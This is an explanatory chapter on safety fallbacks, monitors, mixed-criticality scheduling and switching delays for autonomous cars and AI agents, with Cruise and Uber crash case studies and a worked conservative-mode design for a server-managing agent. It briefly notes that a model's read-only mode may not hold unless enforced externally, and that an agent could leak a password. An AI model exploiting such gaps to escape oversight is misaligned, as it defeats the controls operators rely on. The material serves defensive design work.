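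Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which summarises the US road safety regulator's investigation at its close, quotes Cruise as saying that a car with the new software "would have remained stationary" in this collision. The new software therefore replaced a more elaborate fallback with a simpler one. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the regulator closed the case in January 2025.

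Cruise's handling of the aftermath contributed to its fall. California suspended its driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the first meetings with regulators, but that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of filing a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

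### Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software tools. It is easy to halt, but whether halting it is safe depends on what it has left half finished.

Halting an agent partway through a task can leave the system in an unsafe state. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 files to a new server. For each file, it makes a copy, deletes the original and then updates a database that records where the file is. If a monitor halts the agent after 6,000 files, the collection is split between two servers. If the halt comes just after a deletion, the database also still points to the deleted original.

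One remedy is to keep every step reversible for as long as possible. The agent could copy all the files first, while the originals stay in use. A conventional program would then compare the copies with the originals and switch users to the new server in a single operation. Deletion would come last, perhaps a week later. Anyone could halt the agent before then without losing a file. This plan needs enough storage for two full sets of files, so it also depends on the resource condition.

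Another remedy is to save checkpoints, which are records of a consistent state the system can return to. If each file takes one second, the whole migration takes about 2 hours 47 minutes. A checkpoint every 500 files, at 20 seconds each, adds 400 seconds, or 4 percent. A halt then loses about 4 minutes of work on average and 8 at most. Checkpoints every 50 files would cut the average loss to 25 seconds but add 40 percent to the running time.

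Checkpoints can't undo effects outside the system, such as an email or a payment to another company. A refund may return the money, but the recipient has still seen the payment and may have acted on it.

It can be safer for an agent to finish some actions before stopping. If it halted a £500 transfer between two accounts after the debit but before the credit, the money would disappear. Databases therefore group the two changes into an atomic transaction, which either completes both or cancels both. The fallback should let any open transaction finish, or cancel it, before halting the agent.

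Finishing an atomic action before switching lengthens the switching delay, so atomic actions should be short. It is also dangerous if the action itself is the problem, for example if the monitor has flagged the agent's payment as possibly going to a fraudster. The fallback should then cancel the transaction if it still can. In either case, the database should finish or cancel the transaction, because the operators no longer trust the agent.

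For the same reason, the fallback shouldn't rely on the agent's notes about how far it got. Suppose the agent sends a payment and is halted before it records the confirmation. A fallback that trusts those notes will pay again. A log kept by the payment system would show that the first payment went through. Giving each payment a unique number also helps, because the bank can then ignore a repeated request.

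A halted agent may leave a resource locked. If it has blocked changes to a customer database during a migration, the halt might be harmless for five minutes but disruptive by the next morning. The fallback therefore has to restore the data to a consistent state and then release the lock.

A designer can allow an agent to start an irreversible step only if the fallback could complete or safely abandon the task from every point the step might reach. The safety check in Agrawal and colleagues' staged computations applies the same rule.

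### Keeping the mission feasible

A series of individually safe steps can still make a task impossible to complete. Suppose the delivery robot has enough battery for 1,500 metres and has to travel 1,000 metres to a customer. A planning error sends it 300 metres in the wrong direction along an empty pavement, so a monitor that checks only for collisions does not intervene. The robot is now 1,300 metres from the customer but has only enough battery for 1,200 metres. To reach the customer, it needed to turn back within the first 250 metres of the detour.

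Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor for such errors in a driving simulator. Each simulated car had to pass checkpoints along its route, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal with limited fuel. They inserted faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel. The monitor predicted the results of each command several steps ahead. If it predicted a danger on the road or a mission that could no longer succeed, it rejected the command, and a fallback kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

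| Monitor | Missions completed | Fallback actions per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Trajectory-safety filter | 40% | 49.6 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission, predicted ahead | 73% | 5.4 |

Each figure comes from 108 runs, and the margin of error for the completion rates is 8 or 9 percentage points. The Simplex monitor and the trajectory filter detected none of the mission faults. The monitor that checked mission rules in the current state detected faults in 41 percent of cases, but the system completed no more missions with it than with no monitor, often because it intervened too late. As with a moving robot, the monitor has to act while the mission is still in a recoverable state.

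The predictive monitor still failed in about a quarter of the runs, even though the simulator defined the mission exactly. Many AI agents' monitors would lack that advantage. A monitor can calculate whether a car has enough fuel to reach its goal, but calculating whether an agent can still "tidy up the customer records" would be much harder, since nobody has specified what counts as success.

### Whether the fallback beats the component it replaces

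A simple fallback may be well verified and still do worse than an imperfect learned component in the very situations that trigger it. These tend to be difficult situations, and a fallback with few sensors and few options may be poorly equipped for them. The fallback without lane detection in Bansal and colleagues' simulations, for instance, usually stopped the car for a harmless obstacle. Tsai and Hariri's trajectory filter intervened about 50 times per run, and its cars entered restricted areas in 41 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent when there was no monitor. (The difference is within the margin of error, but the interventions clearly didn't help.)

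Whether the objection succeeds depends on how often the alarms are real as well as on how safe the fallback is. In the previous section's example, only 1 alarm in 106 was real. Suppose that the learned component causes a crash half the time when its assumption has failed, and almost never otherwise. Ignoring an alarm then carries a 0.5 / 106, or about 0.5 percent, chance of a crash. The car should therefore stop on a quiet street if stopping there causes a crash 0.1 percent of the time, but it would be safer ignoring the alarm in a motorway lane if stopping there causes one 1 percent of the time.

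If a better monitor were used and half of its alarms were real, ignoring an alarm would lead to a crash 25 percent of the time, and even stopping on the motorway would be much safer than that. Designers therefore have to compare the fallback with the learned component in the situations that set off the alarm, including false alarms. A comparison over all driving would mostly cover conditions that both handle without difficulty.

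The assumed 50 percent is the weak point in this calculation. Designers know least about how a learned component behaves outside its envelope, whereas they can test a simple fallback thoroughly. This favors the fallback when the two estimates are close, but it can't justify using a fallback known to be dangerous in a particular place.

The Cruise collision supports using a simple fallback, since remaining stationary would have been safer than the more sophisticated manoeuvre. But remaining stationary could be disastrous for a car stopped on a level crossing. A car could choose between several simple fallbacks, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the component that has failed. For example, it could use satellite positioning to detect that it is on a motorway even when its cameras have failed.

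A milder response is sometimes better than any of these. The National Academies describe a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let the system recognise the object. This relies on the doubtful vision system again, but the car is moving slowly enough to stop if the object remains unidentified.

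## What to drop, what to degrade and what to keep

In the original scheduling theory, conservative mode drops every low-criticality task and runs the rest. This simplifies the proofs, but many engineers who build certified systems reject it because, under their safety standards, a low-criticality function may still be necessary.

### Why a low level does not make a function dispensable

Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, compared the scheduling model with standards for industrial equipment (IEC 61508), cars (ISO 26262) and aircraft (DO-178C). In all three standards, a function's level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test it. ISO 26262 has four levels, from A, the least strict, to D. The level depends on how badly a failure could injure someone, how likely the dangerous situation is, and how well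 the people involved could avert the harm. Two functions whose failures would be equally severe and equally hard to control can therefore end up at A and D if the failure of one is dangerous only in a rare situation.

Suppose a level A function matters only on ice. Because ice is rare, dropping the function occasionally would add little risk if the drops came at random. But if ice also makes the car's sensor software run longer than usual, the mode change will tend to drop the function when the car needs it.

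ISO 26262 also lets engineers build a high-criticality function from several dissimilar components of lower criticality. For example, two independent obstacle detectors at level B might together justify level D. Burns and Davis point out that dropping either one would undermine the safety argument for the whole function.

Ernst and Di Natale (2016), in *Mixed Criticality Systems-A History of Misconceptions?*, find that industry and much of the research community pursue different objectives. Graydon and Bate trace part of the dispute to vocabulary. They would use "importance" for the consequences of a late task and "confidence" for how much engineers trust the task's time bound.

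Esper and colleagues also expect certification authorities to find that the scheduling model provides too little isolation between tasks, a problem that better vocabulary would not fix. The standards require functions at different levels to be independent in both memory and timing, but in the model a critical task's response time depends on how the scheduler treats less critical tasks. Esper and colleagues recommend suspending only tasks that have no safety role.

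### The reply from the scheduling researchers

Burns defends the mode change as graceful degradation. Since even C(LO) is probably somewhat pessimistic, a task that exceeds it is presumably faulty, and most engineers accept that a faulty system may have to do less. IEC 61508 also describes graceful degradation, in which a system short of resources keeps its higher-priority functions and gives up others. Esper and colleagues observe that this passage refers to priority, not criticality. Both sides accept that a system may drop some functions, but they disagree about how to choose them.

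Burns and Davis also distinguish verifying a system from ensuring its survival at run time. To verify the system, engineers must show that less critical work can delay critical work only by a bounded amount. Within that bound, the running system can keep as much of the less critical work as it can. Baruah and Burns acknowledge that the original theory dealt only with verification before deployment, and that many of the resulting algorithms cope rather poorly with trouble at run time.

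This answers the objection that the theory requires mass abandonment, but not the one about isolation. The argument from faults is also weaker for AI. For example, a delivery robot in fog has not malfunctioned, and its owner will expect it to do more than the bare minimum every foggy morning.

### Seven ways to cut back

Burns and Davis list seven gentler options, which designers can combine. The delivery robot's video link shows how they differ. Compressing an image takes 50 milliseconds, but if an obstacle check takes its full 60 milliseconds out of every 100, only 40 remain.

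| Option | What happens to the video | What the operator can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Finish jobs already started | One last image arrives, perhaps late | Nothing after that image |
| Lower the priority | Compression uses whatever time is left | No deadline |
| Lengthen the period and deadline | The robot sends an image every 125 ms | 8 images a second, all on time |
| Permit a bounded pattern of misses | The robot skips an image when a check overruns | 2 of every 3 images, if at most 1 check in 3 overruns |
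| Give less computation | The robot sends rougher images that take 40 ms | 10 images a second, at lower quality |
| Move the work elsewhere | Another processor compresses the images | Full service, if that processor has room |
| Abandon tasks in a set order | The video continues until less important work has gone | Full service until its turn comes |

Lowering the priority can create a backlog. If every check takes 60 milliseconds, the computer can compress 8 images a second while the camera still produces 10. Unless the robot discards some images, after one minute the operator will be watching a picture that is 12 seconds old. Lengthening the period to 125 milliseconds avoids this because the robot takes fewer images. The two tasks then need 60/100 + 50/125 = 100 percent of the processor, which is the most EDF can schedule.

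Allowing missed deadlines helps only when overruns are occasional. If every check overran, every image would need 50 milliseconds but have only 40, so all of them would be late. Reducing the computation is the most adjustable option, since the task can be given any amount of time from its full time down to zero, which is the same as abandoning it.

Designers can also prepare several reduced versions of a task. In *A practical degradation model for mixed-criticality systems*, each task can have more than one smaller time budget. The system chooses which tasks to cut back without regard to their criticality. If several tasks overrun at once, the criticality of the overrunning tasks determines how deep the cut is. Experiments on an automotive test rig supported the approach.

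Burns and Jones (2025), in *A specification framework for mixed-criticality scheduling protocols*, offer a way to write down what each task keeps in each mode. They distinguish three kinds of deadline:

- The system must meet a *hard* deadline even if the task itself overruns or its jobs arrive too often.
- It must meet a *brittle* deadline as long as no job does either.
- It may miss a *soft* deadline.

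A task's deadline can be hard in one mode and soft in another. In Burns and Jones's worked example, a mild fault makes low-criticality jobs run less often but leaves their deadlines guaranteed, and a more severe fault makes those deadlines soft. The last mode in a sequence cannot contain any hard deadlines, because the system has no further mode to retreat to. If faults exceed what that mode allows for, the system can only stop. Burns and Jones complain that many papers don't specify this limit.

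### Ranking by importance

Bletsas and colleagues propose using importance to decide which tasks keep running in conservative mode. This requires only a small change to the existing proofs. The calculations for conservative mode now cover the important tasks instead of the critical ones. A task with low criticality but high importance keeps its ordinary time limit. The system may cut short a job that exceeds this limit, but the task's next job runs as usual. If losing even one job would be intolerable, the designers have misclassified the task and should give it high criticality.

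Ranking tasks by importance also lets the system drop them gradually. In a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Mixed Criticality Systems* (Cucu-Grosjean and Davis, 2014), Fleming and Burns expect most overruns to be small, so they calculate in advance how far a critical task can overrun before the system must drop each of the other tasks.

In one example, a critical task normally needs 2 units of time but may need 6. Two low-criticality tasks run after it, both with a deadline of 6. The more important one needs 1 unit and the other needs 2. The classical rule would drop both if the critical task were still running at time 2. But if the critical task finishes by time 3, all the work is done by 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the system can wait until time 3 before dropping the less important task. It can keep the more important one until time 5, since 5 + 1 = 6. The critical task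 can therefore run 50 percent over its normal time without making either of the others miss its deadline.

The ranking is less useful when the low-criticality tasks have higher scheduling priority than the critical one. In another example, a critical task normally needs 5 units of time, may need 15, and has a deadline of 25. By the time it has run for 9 units, two low-criticality tasks may have used another 10, which leaves 6 before the deadline. The critical task may need all 6, so both of the other tasks must stop at the same instant, although one ranks above the other.

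Sometimes the system doesn't need to work through the whole ranking. Burns and Davis describe an interference graph, devised by Huang and colleagues, that records which tasks to drop when a particular critical task overruns. Suppose the robot runs the obstacle check and the video on one processor, and the battery controller and a diagnostic program on another. If the obstacle check overruns, the system drops only the video, because stopping the diagnostics would not give the check any more time.

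### What an AI system gains by cutting back

Dropping the video helps the obstacle check by freeing processor time. In fog, a neural network usually has enough processor time already, and more won't make the network more accurate. An interference graph should therefore also record which functions use a learned component's output. If the robot's camera network becomes unreliable, the robot has to stop using it to find pedestrians and read house numbers, but the battery controller can keep running.

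Some of the seven options apply to AI almost unchanged. An agent can finish an open database transaction before it halts, postpone routine work until computers are idle, or drop its functions in a set order. Whether the others apply depends on what the cut is meant to save.

Reducing computation saves time. BranchyNet, a neural network design from 2016, has early exits that let it classify easy images without running the remaining layers. An overloaded computer could use an early exit for every image and still meet its deadlines, though the results would be less accurate. This would be a poor response to fog, because a shortened network will probably do even worse on difficult images. Switching to a smaller model has the same drawback, but it can make sense when the purpose is to limit what the output can contain, as when a chatbot passes a dangerous request to a weaker model.

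Slowing a vehicle extends many of its physical deadlines. If a pedestrian is standing 5 metres ahead, the delivery robot reaches them in 2.5 seconds at full speed and takes 25 images on the way. At 0.5 metres per second it has 10 seconds and 100 images, and it also needs less distance to stop. Nesti and colleagues tested a small rover that slowed down in this way.

Running fewer agents in parallel saves reviewers' attention. If 20 agents each propose 3 changes an hour and each review takes 2 minutes, reviewing them all takes two people working full time. With three agents, it takes one person 18 minutes an hour.

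Narrower permissions limit the harm that a bad decision can do. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, has a "plan mode" in which it can read files and propose changes but is not supposed to edit anything. Unless a conventional program outside the model enforces read-only access, the agent may still change something. Even enforced read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, since an agent that can read a password and open web pages may be able to send the password to someone else.

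Sending requests to a human for approval is like moving work to another processor, but a slow one that is easily overloaded. If 60 requests arrive in an hour and the reviewer has 20 minutes for them, each gets 20 seconds. The reviewer will probably start approving requests without understanding them, which would make the safeguard ineffective.

### An agent that manages a company's servers

A hypothetical company lets an AI agent run its servers. In a typical hour the agent makes 60 changes without asking anyone:

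- 20 restarts of crashed services
- 10 additions of servers to handle traffic
- 6 security patches
- 12 adjustments to database settings
- 12 deletions of servers and files that nobody seems to use

The agent also makes backups, answers questions from staff and sends every command through a program that logs it. The typical-case assumption is that its changes rarely do damage. The agent switches to conservative mode when three changes in an hour fail an automatic health check.

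In conservative mode, an engineer has to approve every change the agent proposes. Each review takes 2 minutes, so reviewing all 60 changes proposed in an hour would take 120 minutes. The engineer on duty has only 20 minutes an hour for reviews, so the designers have to decide how to use that time.

| Function | Criticality | Importance (1 is highest) | Treatment in conservative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
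| Log every command and its result | High | 1 | Continue in full |
| Restart crashed services | Low | 2 | A fixed script tries three times, then calls the engineer |
| Back up data every hour | High | 3 | A conventional scheduling program takes over |
| Add servers when traffic rises | Low | 4 | A fixed rule adds up to ten servers and removes none |
| Install security patches | High | 5 | The agent proposes each patch and the engineer approves it |
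| Answer staff questions about the servers | Low | 6 | The agent continues with read-only access |
| Adjust database settings | Low | 7 | Stop |
| Delete unused servers and files | High | 8 | Stop |

Deletion shows most clearly why the two rankings have to be separate. It needs high assurance because a mistake could destroy customers' data, but the company can easily do without it for a day. Restarting a service is the reverse, because a needless restart interrupts the service for a few seconds, whereas leaving crashed services down all night could be very expensive.

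The classical rule would keep the high-criticality functions and drop the rest. The agent would stop restarting services but still propose deletions while its judgement is in doubt. Reviewing the 6 patches and 12 deletions would also take 36 minutes, nearly twice the time the engineer has.

Under the plan in the table, only the patches need routine review, which takes 12 minutes. The other 8 minutes are enough to deal with up to four services that the script can't revive. The fixed rule can add at most ten servers, so if a server costs £1 an hour, a false reading of the traffic wastes at most £10 an hour.

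The agent's answers to staff are harder to make safe. Read-only access stops the agent from breaking anything itself, but an employee may act on a wrong answer. The company could label these answers as unreliable until the agent returns to normal mode, or have a conventional program display the figures directly.

### The log that conservative mode needs

Logging is tempting to drop because it has no immediate benefit for users. In IEC 61508's example of graceful degradation, error logging may rank below control of the equipment, so if the control hardware fails, the control function moves to the hardware that was doing the logging.

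That order makes sense for a machine that can run safely without a log. The server agent's conservative mode can't run safely without one, because the engineer uses the log to judge each proposed patch. If a review took 10 minutes without the log instead of 2, the six patches would need an hour of the engineer's time instead of 12 minutes, and the plan would no longer work. The monitor also uses the log to connect failed health checks with the agent's changes, so without the log the company would have little evidence for deciding when to trust the agent again.

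A monitor needs as much assurance as the function it watches, but Esper and colleagues explain that engineers may be able to develop the watched function to a lower standard because the monitor is there. Dropping the monitor removes the justification for that lower standard. The same reasoning should apply to a log that the monitor depends on.

The essential log takes little storage. If each change takes 2 kilobytes to record, 60 changes an hour add up to about 1 gigabyte a year. The designers can reserve that space in advance, on a machine where the agent can't alter or delete the records. If disks fill up, the system can discard detailed debugging output, which takes far more room.

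### When a single ranking fails

A ranking of functions doesn't show which ones depend on others. Suppose the agent also maintains an inventory of which services run on which servers, and the restart script uses it to find the right machine. A designer might rank this task last because it looks like housekeeping. A few hours after the agent stops updating the inventory, the script could be restarting the wrong servers.

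The simplest remedy is to rank each function at least as high as the most important function that depends on it. Fleming and Burns similarly group tasks into applications, so that the system keeps or drops each group as a whole. Another remedy is to make the dependent function tolerate missing input. Graydon and Bate had heard in confidence of developers who let a high-assurance function use data from a low-assurance one, and designed the high-assurance function to cope without that data until its source restarted. The restart script could do the same by confirming that a service is on a machine before restarting it.

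Importance also changes with circumstances. Burns notes that some tasks may be more critical during take-off than during taxiing. The server table ranks security patches fifth, which is reasonable on an ordinary day. But if attackers are already exploiting the flaw a patch would fix, that patch should probably rank above everything except the log.

Designers can prepare separate rankings for only a few situations, because someone has to test every ranking the system might use, and eight functions can be ranked in 40,320 ways. The agent would not have to choose which ranking applies. An engineer could switch between the prepared rankings by declaring a security incident, or a conventional program could do so when it receives a verified warning.

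The designers only have to rank two functions against each other if they compete for the same resource or one depends on the other. Burns and Jones allow criticality to be a partial order, in which some pairs of tasks are unranked, and importance could work the same way. In the server example, backups and patches don't need to be ranked against each other as long as the backups use no engineer time.

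Even among competing functions, a strict order can produce bad results. Suppose that in a difficult hour the restart script calls the engineer ten times. Restarts rank above patches, so reviewing them takes all 20 minutes and the engineer approves no patches. If every hour is like this, the servers are never patched, even though most of the restarts may be trivial. A strict ranking puts the tenth restart ahead of the first patch even when the patch matters more. The designers could instead reserve 4 minutes an hour for patches, enough for two, and leave 16 for restarts, enough for eight.

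## How fast the switch must be

A safe fallback is useless if it takes over too late. The switching delay has three parts: detection, which lasts until the monitor raises an alarm; decision, which lasts until the system chooses a response; and handover, which lasts until the fallback has control. The fallback then needs time to act, for example by braking. All of these steps must finish before the hazard occurs.

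### The time budget

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping takes

15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

which leaves 17.5 metres for everything else. The car covers that distance in 17.5 / 15 = 1.17 seconds. For a distance d, speed v and braking rate a, the condition is

detection + decision + handover ≤ (d − v² / 2a) / v

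If detection takes 0.5 seconds, decision 0.1 and handover 0.2, the car stops with 5.5 metres to spare. If detection takes a full second instead, the car hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s, so designers have to allow for the slowest case of each step.

The table shows how speed and braking rate change the budget, with the obstacle still at 40 metres.

| Speed | Braking rate | Stopping distance | Time left for the switch |
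|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 3 s |
| 15 m/s | 5 m/s² | 22.5 m | 1.17 s |
| 15 m/s, wet road | 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | 0.17 s |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 0 s |

As with the delivery robot, slowing down buys time. Dropping from 15 to 10 m/s more than doubles the budget.

### Immediate, bounded and phased changes

Handover takes longer if the system first finishes work left over from normal mode. Burns distinguishes three protocols:

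- *Immediate.* The system aborts or suspends the old mode's jobs and starts the new mode's jobs at once.
- *Bounded.* The system lets the old jobs finish, which takes at most a known time, and then starts the new ones.
- *Phased.* The old jobs finish while new ones are already starting, so the two modes overlap.

Suppose the delivery robot's computer has just started a map update when a trigger arrives. The update needs 6 milliseconds and must finish within 10. Conservative mode has two tasks, a brake controller that needs 2 milliseconds and a route recorder that needs 5. Each has a period and deadline of 10 milliseconds.

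| Protocol | Map update | Brake controller first finishes | Route recorder first finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Aborted or suspended | 2 ms | 7 ms |
| Bounded | Finishes at 6 ms | 8 ms | 13 ms |
| Phased | Finishes at 8 ms | 2 ms | 15 ms |

The phased change gets the brakes working as fast as the immediate one and still saves the map, but it can overload the system during the change. The old mode needs 6 milliseconds of work in every 10 and the new mode needs 7, so if all the new tasks start at once, 13 milliseconds of work are due within the first 10. The schedule in the table avoids this by releasing the route recorder 5 milliseconds late. Engineers calculate such offsets in advance, assuming the worst case, in which every old task releases a job just before the change.

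An immediate switch suits an emergency in which the old work is expendable. It is also the only option when a task is stuck in an infinite loop, because the task will never finish. If the system suspends the old jobs instead of aborting them, they can continue from where they stopped when it returns to normal mode.

A bounded change is the easiest to verify because the modes never overlap. The system can wait until no old work is left, so nothing from before the switch affects what happens after it. This suits planned changes, such as a driver switching on cruise control. But the wait can last longer than one job if the system has to empty a buffer of sensor readings or deliver messages already in transit.

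Systems spread over several computers, including teams of AI agents on different machines, have to use phased changes because the trigger can't reach every computer at the same moment. If the order to halt takes two seconds to reach the last agent, that agent may act for those two seconds on data that the others have stopped updating.

### A second trigger during a change

Fog might make a car start switching to a slower mode, and an obstacle might then appear before the switch is complete. Designers usually avoid analysing such cases by forbidding a second change until the first has finished. Burns adds that the system may have to wait for an idle instant before it can confirm that the first change has finished.

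The wait uses up some of the available time. If each change takes 0.8 seconds and the obstacle appears 0.1 seconds into the first, the second change starts 0.7 seconds after the obstacle appears and takes effect at 1.5 seconds, but the car at 15 m/s had only 1.17 seconds.

Mixed-criticality scheduling makes the problem harder to avoid because a job can overrun at any time, including during a planned change. Burns illustrates this with a simple cruise control that has three operating modes (standby, speed control and collision avoidance) and two levels of criticality. Engineers have to make eight checks even without phased changes. Phased changes add more, and when a phased change coincides with an overrun, even identifying the worst case may be difficult.

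One option is to let an emergency mode change interrupt any other. Engineers then have to verify that the emergency fallback works from every half-finished change, which is easier if the fallback does not depend on the interrupted mode. A brake controller with its own sensor and processor could meet this condition.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was behind the wheel. The table follows the timeline of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The distances are estimates from the recorded speeds.

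| Seconds before impact | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 m | Radar detects the woman and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 100 m | The label changes to unknown object |
| 4.2 | 80 m | The label changes to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 50 m | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 49 m | The label changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | 28 m | The label changes to unknown object, now partly in the car's path, and the system plans to steer around it |
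| 1.2 | 22 m | The label changes to bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 4 m | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Under 1 m | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | 0 m | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the system also discarded her earlier positions. It therefore predicted that she would either stay where she was or move along the next lane like traffic, and didn't recognise that she was walking into the car's path.

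Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Under those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It had 108 metres at first detection, which left 66 metres, or 3.3 seconds, for detection, decision and handover. The system took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger, so it was already 1.1 seconds too late when the deliberate delay began.

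Uber called the delay "action suppression". The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so the system held back for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

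The delay still mattered because the car could brake harder than Uber's limits allowed. Police calculated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop when the delay began, and it had about 22. Even if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would have hit her at roughly 20 mph instead of 39.

Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, because the slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10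 mph.

A system can guard against false alarms without doing nothing while it waits. Suppose the car at 15 m/s gets a first alarm 0.5 seconds after the obstacle appears and needs another second to confirm it. If it keeps its speed until then, it needs 15 × 1.5 + 22.5 = 45 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during the second of checking, it needs only

7.5 + 14 + 13² / (2 × 5) = 38.4 metres

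and stops in time. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has lost 2 m/s of speed.

The changing labels could also have triggered the switch. When they began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, the car was 72 metres away and still had about 1.5 seconds to spare under Uber's own braking limits. A rule that slowed the car for any nearby object it couldn't classify consistently would sometimes have slowed it needlessly, but this does little harm when the braking is gentle.

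After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. The company also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator in each car.

### When the fallback is a person

Uber's design suppressed braking for one second and relied on the operator to act in that time. The operator was looking down, where a phone was streaming a television show, from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But such an operator would have been watching the woman for several seconds, while someone who looks up only when an alarm sounds needs much longer than one second to act.

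Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated car. They define takeover time as the time from the car's request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. In an earlier analysis they cite, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, and the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels 41 metres in 2.72 seconds, so in the example above an average driver would hit the obstacle before steering or braking.

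Manufacturers' data on 1,143 takeovers give a shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that results from real cars and from simulators can differ substantially.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget because a minority of drivers take far longer. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower than that would need 8 seconds, more than the 7 seconds that many experiments allow. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that the spread of takeover times grows with the average, so conditions that slow drivers down, such as using a handheld device or doing a visual task, also make their takeover times less predictable.

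The evidence conflicts on whether drivers respond faster in an emergency. Urgency was associated with shorter takeover times in the analysis of 129 studies, but with times 36.7 percent longer in *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies. The latter also links short takeover times to harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. A designer therefore shouldn't count on urgency to make drivers faster, or assume that a fast response will be safe.

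Giving drivers more warning helps up to a point. In the analysis of 51 studies, each extra second of warning lengthened takeover time by only 1.8 percent. Increasing the warning from 7 seconds to the 10 that Mercedes-Benz gives would add about 0.15 seconds to an average takeover and leave the driver nearly 3 more seconds to act. But Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse when the warning is much too long, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

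In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose adjusting the timing of the warning to the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer for the manoeuvre itself. To find the right buffer, they put 57 people in a driving simulator at 100 km/h, with a crash scene 7 seconds ahead. Safety and comfort were best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the driver took over.

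That result may partly reflect the drivers' skill. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so those with 5 to 6 seconds left had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. Giving slower drivers a longer warning might not make them drive as well.

Adding a 5.5-second buffer to the average takeover time gives a warning of about 8.2 seconds. In that time, a car at 100 km/h travels 228 metres, which is farther than the 180-metre reach of the long-range radar on Uber's car. A person can therefore be the fallback for something the car can anticipate, such as the end of the mapped area, but a sudden obstacle requires an automatic system to act first. The driver may take control later, though the handover itself can cause surprise and confusion.

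### When the fallback is slow AI reasoning

A large AI model may choose a better response to an unfamiliar situation than a fixed rule would, but it may take seconds to choose. If the model needs 3 seconds, the car can't wait for it at 15 m/s, because the car must start braking within 1.17 seconds. At 10 m/s the car could just wait, since it would travel 30 metres in that time and need 10 more to stop.

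*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) describes an early design that combined a fast detector with a slow reasoner. The detector converted descriptions of what a robot observed into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared them with stored examples from normal operation. This is much faster than generating text. If an observation was unusual, a larger language model assessed whether it was dangerous and selected which prepared fallback to use. In the meantime, the robot followed only paths from which all the prepared fallbacks remained possible.

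This last step makes a slow reasoner safe. The robot stays in a state from which it can recover by several routes, and the reasoner only has to choose among them before they diverge. If the reasoner doesn't answer in time, the system needs a default that involves no reasoning. To keep every route open, the robot may have to slow down or take a less direct path whenever the detector raises an alarm.

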